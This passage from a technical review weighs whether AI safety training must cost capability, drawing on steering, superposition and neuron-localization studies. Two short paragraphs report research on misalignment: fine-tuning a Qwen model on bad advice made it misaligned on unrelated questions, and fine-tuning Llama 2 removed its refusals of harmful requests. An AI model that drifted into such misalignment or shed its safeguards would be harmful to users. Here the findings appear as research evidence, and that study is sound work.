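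The cosine between two behaviours' directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%. The cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. A developer therefore cannot conclude that steering is safe just because the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

The side effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. No formula based only on the angle between the two directions can produce this asymmetry, because the angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

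Ong and colleagues did better by using one kind of direction to steer a behaviour and another, from a probe, to detect it. They also used ordinary text to learn how activity at the steered layer relates to activity a few layers later. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects across the three models and two ways of holding out behaviours.

| Prediction method | Rank correlation |
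|---|---|
| Cosine between two steering directions | 0.14–0.28 |
| Steering direction compared with a probe | 0.22–0.34 |
| The same, allowing for change between layers | 0.27–0.39 |
| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | 0.79–0.91 |

This last method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest. A behaviour's average response to other steering predicted the *size* of an effect better than this method did. This fits the objection that unit-length directions discard information about sensitivity.

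These results do not refute Young's theory, because the slope of a capability need not match a steering direction or a probe, and because the scores were judge ratings of behaviour, not accuracy on tests of utility. But Young suggests using probes, and the comparison with probes left most of the pattern unexplained.

### Whether wider models pay less

Young's boldest claim concerns scale. Safety and a capability may overlap because of the data. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for example, both require a model of the reader's beliefs, so no increase in size would separate them. They may also overlap because space is short. A layer of width d has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and models seem to represent many more features than that, an arrangement called *superposition*. Unrelated features must then overlap slightly. Young's scaling law adds the two parts:

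τ(d) = τ₀ + R(d)

The first part, τ₀, is fixed by the data. The second, R(d), shrinks roughly as m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities.

If a model has a width of 4,096 and 100 unrelated capabilities with random directions, the second part of the rate is about 100/4,096, or 0.024. Holding all 100 capabilities fixed would leave √(1 − 0.024), or 98.8%, of the safety gain. Doubling the width would halve the rate to 0.012. If another capability had a data-driven cosine of −0.6 with safety, doubling the width would lower the total rate only from about 0.38 to 0.37, and no increase in width would bring it below 0.36.

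Each unrelated capability's cosine with the safety step would typically be about 1/64 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. A full safety step would therefore slightly improve about half of the capabilities and slightly harm the rest. This makes random overlap a poor explanation for a large general loss of utility.

Young proposes separating the two parts by training a family of models at increasing widths and measuring each capability's tax rate. The rates for arithmetic and translation should fall as 1/d, so an eightfold increase in width would cut them to an eighth. The rates for persuasive writing and chemistry should level off above zero. No published test of this prediction seems to exist. A falling curve alone would be weak evidence, because random errors in two estimated directions also overlap less as the width grows. A stronger test would be to train every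 model to the same level of safety and check whether the losses on benchmarks follow the signed cosines.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides the nearest support for the 1/d rate. It examined the vectors that language models use to choose the next token (a word or part of one) in four model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. But these vectors represent tokens, and the directions for safety or mathematics might behave differently.

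In the simplified network of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width. Below that width, the network leaves out some features. A very narrow model might therefore lack a capability, instead of storing it in a direction that overlaps with safety.

Behavioural evidence does not settle how the trade-off changes with model size either. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed earlier work and found no direct measurement of how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. One older study in the review found that training on human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. The signed frontier, unlike a tax rate that is never negative, can describe this gain if the cosine turns positive in larger models, but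 nobody measured it there.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) measured the cosine between models' average activity on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.51 at 125 million parameters to 0.88 at 13 billion, which Amin interprets as growing cooperation. But if the squared cosine predicts the size of the trade-off, the same results would suggest that the trade-off grew steeply, from 0.26 to 0.77. Neither interpretation is secure. The averages may be similar only because both sets of prompts are ordinary English, and they don't show which change in activity would improve either ability.

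### From activity back to weights

The same change in weights during training can shift a model's activity differently on every prompt. Young writes this shift as δ(x) = J(x)Δθ, where Δθ is the change in weights and J(x) is a matrix of slopes for prompt x. The theory replaces these shifts with their average. Young considers the average suitable for benchmark scores but not for adversarial attacks.

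The average shift can give a wrong prediction even on benchmarks. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful requests and half are mathematics problems, and the cosine between the safety and mathematics directions is −0.6. A change in weights shifts the activity by B along the safety direction on harmful requests and leaves it unchanged on mathematics problems. The average shift is 0.5B, so the theory predicts a mathematics loss of 0.3B, but the true loss is zero. Null-space methods such as NSPO search for updates of this kind. Young attributes the success of these methods to a nearly perpendicular safety direction, but they could work at any angle if the two kinds of prompt produce different enough inputs.

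*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that a direction in a model's activity may reveal little about its weights. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on narrow bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing a small subspace from the model's activity throughout training cut this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient left the rate at 26.6%, against 26.7% in the comparison run. The study covers only one model, and removing the subspace from activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on.

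Developers could avoid the conversion by applying Young's derivation directly to the weights. They would replace v and k with the negative gradients for safety and the capability, which are the directions in weight space that most improve each one. The frontier formula stays the same, and the best step that keeps the capability fixed is the projected step that Sun and colleagues already use in OGPSA. But the angle between the gradients is valid only for small steps, so measuring it once before training might not predict the final loss of capability.

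## Why shared parameters do not by themselves show a trade-off

Researchers often find that safety and utility depend on many of the same weights, neurons or directions, and it is tempting to infer that training for one must harm the other. Written out in full, that inference has four premises:

1. The parameters that researchers located are a property of the model, not of their method or data.
2. Both objectives causally depend on those parameters.
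3. The objectives need different things from them.
4. No other arrangement of the weights would let the model do as well on both objectives as it could on either alone.

The last premise would be enough by itself, because it states that a trade-off exists. The other premises give a reason to believe this and link the trade-off to particular parameters. A measured overlap is evidence, at most, that both objectives depend on the same parameters. It doesn't show how each objective depends on them, or whether a different arrangement would serve both.

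### Whether the overlap is a property of the model

Some results are highly repeatable. Chen and colleagues found almost the same safety neurons whichever random seed they used in training. But a method can repeat the same mistake every time, and the amount of overlap varies with the method and the unit:

| Study | Unit | Chosen by | Other objective | Share of safety units that the other objective also uses |
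|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SNIP | single weights | estimated effect on the loss | utility | at least 39% |
| Li and colleagues, SafeNeuron | rows and columns of weight matrices | change in a layer's output | utility | at least 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | change in activity during training | helpfulness | about 75% |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | feed-forward neurons | average activity | helpfulness | 50% or 67% |

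The first two figures are lower limits because they cover only the units that recurred with all ten safety datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the true shares may be closer together than they look. The last figure depends on how one interprets an ambiguous statistic, and the studies used different models. Even so, none of these percentages can be treated as the single correct measure of overlap between safety and utility.

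A finding is more convincing when different methods produce it. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of Llama 2's weights for safety with the top 5% for utility, and separately compared the main directions for each objective. Both comparisons showed less overlap in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, so this difference probably reflects something about the model.

A method can also pick a fairly arbitrary set of neurons that still works. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that the activity of a few neurons can be used to detect false answers from a language model. The method trains a classifier on the activity of all 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that makes it ignore nearly all of them. On biomedical questions, the classifier needed only eight neurons to tell a wrong answer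 from a right one in 97% of pairs.

Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had activity that correlated strongly with that of a neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty used for selection keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. With a penalty that instead spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons stayed near the top of the ranking.

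The neurons selected for biomedical questions did not overlap with those selected for general web questions. Yet the classifier trained on web questions distinguished wrong biomedical answers from right ones in 81% of pairs. Two behaviours that rely on the same signal could therefore appear to use separate neurons just because the method selected different proxies for that signal.

### Whether both objectives depend on the located parts

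Selecting neurons by their activity can pick out neurons that have no special role in the behaviour being studied. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe outlier neurons whose activity can be 20 times that of others in the same layer. These neurons tend to be selected in any comparison of activity, and even storing their values imprecisely can badly damage a model. A researcher could select the same outlier neurons for both safety and mathematics, switch them off, see both abilities fail, and wrongly conclude that the two share a mechanism.

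Ablation also shows only that a part is necessary. Breaking one part can stop the whole mechanism from working, so a successful ablation doesn't show that researchers have found the other parts.

Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, small sets of connections that are *sufficient* for a task. For example, they gave a model the words "The keys on the cabinet" and replaced the activity in all but a few connections with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are" to "is", those few connections were sufficient. They accepted a circuit if it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

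They did this for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and the other five tested abilities such as recalling facts and comparing numbers. Overlap barely separated the two groups, with a median IoU of 0.15 between two language-form tasks and 0.11 between tasks from different groups.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. On a scale where the full model scores 1, the median score was 0.11 among the language-form tasks and 0.14 among the others, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the groups. All of these scores are low, but the language-form tasks now clustered together. Circuits can evidently do related work with mostly different connections, so counting shared parts is a poor way to test whether two abilities share a mechanism.

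Causal effects can also be real but very small. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine of the selected neurons, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They describe this as an effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compared it with no intervention. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so general damage may explain more than half of the drop.

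Even a correct account of which parts a model uses now may not predict what happens when someone changes them. Hase and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2023 experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They edited one layer at a time to overwrite facts the model had learned, such as the country a university is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the university's name so that the model no longer produced the right answer, then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of the right answer recovered, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

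Hase and colleagues found evidence that an edit does not have to be made where the model stores the fact. Edits did not generally work better when the edited layer carried more information about the fact. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and near zero in most layers. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. The fact's location never explained more than 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

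Their suggested explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't dismiss locating methods, which can show how information flows through a model. But where information flows is a separate question from where a change will work. An argument about trade-offs depends on the second question, because it is a prediction about the effect of further training.

### Two objectives can share every neuron without interfering

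When researchers copied the activity of shared neurons between a safe model and a helpful one, performance improved on one objective and fell on the other. The same result can occur in a network with two neurons even when the objectives don't conflict.

Let the neurons' activities be a and b. Safety depends on their sum, a + b, and utility on their difference, a − b. Training for one objective at a time might give the first two trained models in this table:

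| Model | a | b | Safety (a + b) | Utility (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained for safety | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained for utility | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained for both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both neurons matter to both objectives, so the overlap is complete. The second neuron has opposite values in the two specialised models, and copying both neurons' activity from one specialised model to the other would exchange safety for utility. Yet the last model does as well as each specialised model on that specialist's objective. Safety improves along the direction (1, 1) and utility along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so moving along one does not change the score on the other objective.

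The example assumes that each neuron's activity can increase or decrease without reaching a limit. If activity could range only from 0 to 1, safety would be highest at (1, 1) and utility at (1, 0), so no value of the second neuron would maximize both. Perpendicular directions prevent interference only while neither neuron is at its limit.

Real models are also unlikely to separate objectives this cleanly. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that perfectly perpendicular circuits are improbable, because they would limit how many circuits fit into a given set of parameters. But adjusting how much each neuron changes can often compensate for imperfect separation. Suppose utility depends on a − 1.2b instead. Raising both neurons by 1 now adds 2 to safety and lowers utility by 0.2. Raising a by 1.09 and b by 0.91 adds the same amount to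 safety and leaves utility almost unchanged. If the neurons can change far enough, this adjustment fails only when the two objectives depend on the same combination of neurons with opposite signs.

Brains seem to use a similar arrangement. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* reports that the same neurons carry signals for both arms, but that the two signals lie along different dimensions of the neurons' joint activity. This may help explain how one arm can move while the other stays still.

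Research on the brain also suggests caution about perpendicular directions, because perpendicular signals can be closely linked. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, neural activity during preparation for movement was nearly perpendicular to activity during movement, yet it accurately predicted that later activity.

The directions researchers find by fitting may also differ from the ones a system uses. For example, one hypothesis holds that neural activity during movement preparation doesn't move the arm because its effects on the muscles cancel out, just as raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves a + b unchanged. To test this, researchers fitted weights that predict muscle activity from neural activity. Lebedev (2017) objects in *Cortical activity in the null space* that such weights reflect correlations and need not match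 real connections. The same applies to probes in language models. Even if two probes are perpendicular, the directions the model uses may not be.

### When both objectives need the same thing

Some shared parts probably serve both objectives in the same way. Wei and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a request in order to refuse it sensibly, and it also needs that understanding to answer well. Neurons that represent what the user is asking would therefore rank high for both objectives, and training that improved or damaged those neurons would help or harm both objectives together.

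Hanna and colleagues may have found shared components of this kind. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, even for tasks as different as grammar and recalling capital cities. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less. The function of this common part is still unclear, but there is no reason to think it creates a conflict between the tasks.

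An overlap count, like the squared cosine in Young's theory, has no sign. The same high overlap could mean that safety and utility rise and fall together, that they trade off, or that they don't affect each other.

### More features than neurons

Parameter sharing may be normal in neural networks. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a question or the colour red. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a small network can use superposition, storing more features than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping directions.

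"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

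The features, in order around the pentagon, are A to E. The network can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of its activity with that feature's direction. If only A is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for A, about 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Researchers call the false readings for B to E *interference*. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero removes all of them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that positive interference is the harmful kind for a network that removes negative values.

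This filtering can fail when two features are active at once. If A and C are both active, their readings fall to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the reading for B, which lies between them, rises to 0.62. After the subtraction, the network misses A and C and detects B, which is absent. But if each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, A and C are active together only 1% of the time, so storing three extra features may be worth the occasional error.

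When a network's features share neurons regardless of meaning, finding that safety and mathematics share neurons is weak evidence of a special link between them. Interference matters only when both features are active. An ordinary algebra problem rarely contains a dangerous request, but a question about making a toxic chemical could activate features for both danger and chemistry.

Superposition doesn't rule out a trade-off. The network with frequently active features had to drop three of them because it lacked the capacity to represent them all. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

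### Whether another arrangement would serve both

Even if two objectives need incompatible things from the same neurons, the model might be able to meet one of them with other neurons. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found considerable redundancy of this kind in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a simple direction to the activity of these heads made the model's replies more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so truthfulness seemed to be located in the selected heads.

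Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple direction with an edit optimised on pairs of true and false answers. The optimised edit often worked as well at random heads as at the chosen ones, and about as well as a similar edit spread across all the heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these heads were each enough alone, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

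A model can avoid falsehoods by giving empty answers, so Wang and Veitch scored replies for both truthfulness and informativeness. At the same 16 heads, the optimised edit balanced the two much better than the simple direction did. A researcher who had tried only the simple direction could have wrongly attributed the trade-off to the heads, when it came mostly from the crude edit.

Freezing experiments suggest that safety behaviour can also change through many weights. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67% of Llama 2's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. This result is weaker evidence of redundancy than Wang and Veitch's, because breaking a behaviour is easier than building one, and a good compromise needs weights that support both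 objectives.

Most of the measures of conflict describe a model only at its present weights, so they can miss a better solution elsewhere. In the earlier example with a single parameter w, the losses were (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², and no value of w suited both. Suppose the first is the safety loss and the second the utility loss, and multiply both by (w − 5)²/25. Near zero the losses barely change, but there is now a perfect solution at w = 5:

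| w | Safety loss | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0, both objectives depend on the parameter, but their gradients are exactly opposed, so no small step helps both. A researcher who looked only there would be wrong to conclude that the objectives must trade off. Ordinary training on the sum of the losses, starting from w = 0 with small steps, would also get stuck nearby, because the sum rises to about 3.7 before it falls to zero.

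It is reasonable to count only solutions that training can reach, since a developer can't use the others. But this changes the claim to one about a trade-off for a particular starting model and training method, and the natural way to measure that trade-off is to compare methods. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman replaced full fine-tuning with a rank-1 LoRA correction, most of the loss in reasoning ability disappeared.

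### Conflict without shared parameters

Separate parameters don't guarantee that two objectives are compatible. Suppose a company leaves its chatbot unchanged and blocks dangerous requests with a second model that shares no parameters with the first. Suppose also that 100 people ask the same question about a toxic chemical, that 90 of them have legitimate reasons, and that nothing in their wording shows which 90.

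Blocking every request stops 10 harmful uses and turns away 90 legitimate users. Blocking half at random stops about 5 and turns away about 45. Every setting turns away nine legitimate users for each harmful use it stops. If the only choices are to block or answer, retraining either model can't improve this ratio, because the conflict comes from the requests themselves.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that could serve as such a filter. It uses the activity of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt to predict whether the reply will be harmful, so the system can refuse before writing anything. After training on one benchmark, the detector averaged 79.4% accuracy on four others. The filter does not change the model's weights, but it will presumably refuse some harmless requests.

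The same kind of conflict can arise between two neurons in one model. Suppose the probability of refusal is σ(r − h), where r is the activity of one neuron and h is the activity of another. With r = 2 and h = 0, the model refuses 88% of the time. If training for helpfulness raises h to 2, refusals fall to 50%, even though r is still 2.

Whether these two neurons count as shared depends on the method used to select them. A method that looks for neurons active during refusals might select only the first for safety. A method based on the loss would select both neurons for both objectives, because either can change the reply. But by that definition, any neuron that affects the choice between refusing and answering is shared, so we can learn little from the overlap about where a conflict comes from.

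### Evidence that would make the inference sound

Researchers would need to begin by showing that the shared parts don't depend on one method or dataset. Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any set of selected neurons:

- look for close stand-ins outside the set;
- repeat the selection on resampled data;
- compare it with a different way of ranking neurons;
- compare the effect of changing the neurons with that of changing random ones from the same layers;
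- repeat the selection with other datasets and models.

Their cut-offs for passing these checks are rules of thumb. They also didn't test whether switching the neurons off damaged general ability, and a study of safety and utility would need that test.

To show that both objectives depend on the shared parts, researchers would need to test sufficiency as well as run ablations. Following Hanna and colleagues, they could find a circuit for refusing harmful requests and one for solving mathematics problems, then test whether each circuit can do the other's task. They could also keep only the connections common to both circuits and measure how much of each ability remains.

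To show that the objectives need incompatible things, researchers would have to look for a compromise and fail to find one. Swapping activity between two specialised models isn't enough, because in the two-neuron example no swap would produce the solution a = 2, b = 0. A better test would optimise the activity of the shared parts three times on the same prompts, once for safety, once for utility and once for both. If the joint result fell well short of the separate ones, the objectives would conflict, at least for that kind of edit. Repeating the test with an equally large and influential set of unshared parts would show whether the sharing was responsible.

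A training experiment could then test the prediction that safety training that freezes the shared parts reduces utility less than safety training that freezes a matched set of other parts, when both reach the same level of safety. Cai and colleagues found no such advantage in the closest existing test, on Llama's attention heads.

No experiment can rule out that some other arrangement of a model's billions of weights would do better on both objectives. If many training methods, starting points and model sizes all led to the same frontier, a better arrangement would be less likely to exist, though a new method could still find one. A trade-off can be proved when two objectives reward opposite replies to the same request, but that proof depends on how the replies are scored, so it doesn't require measuring the parameters.
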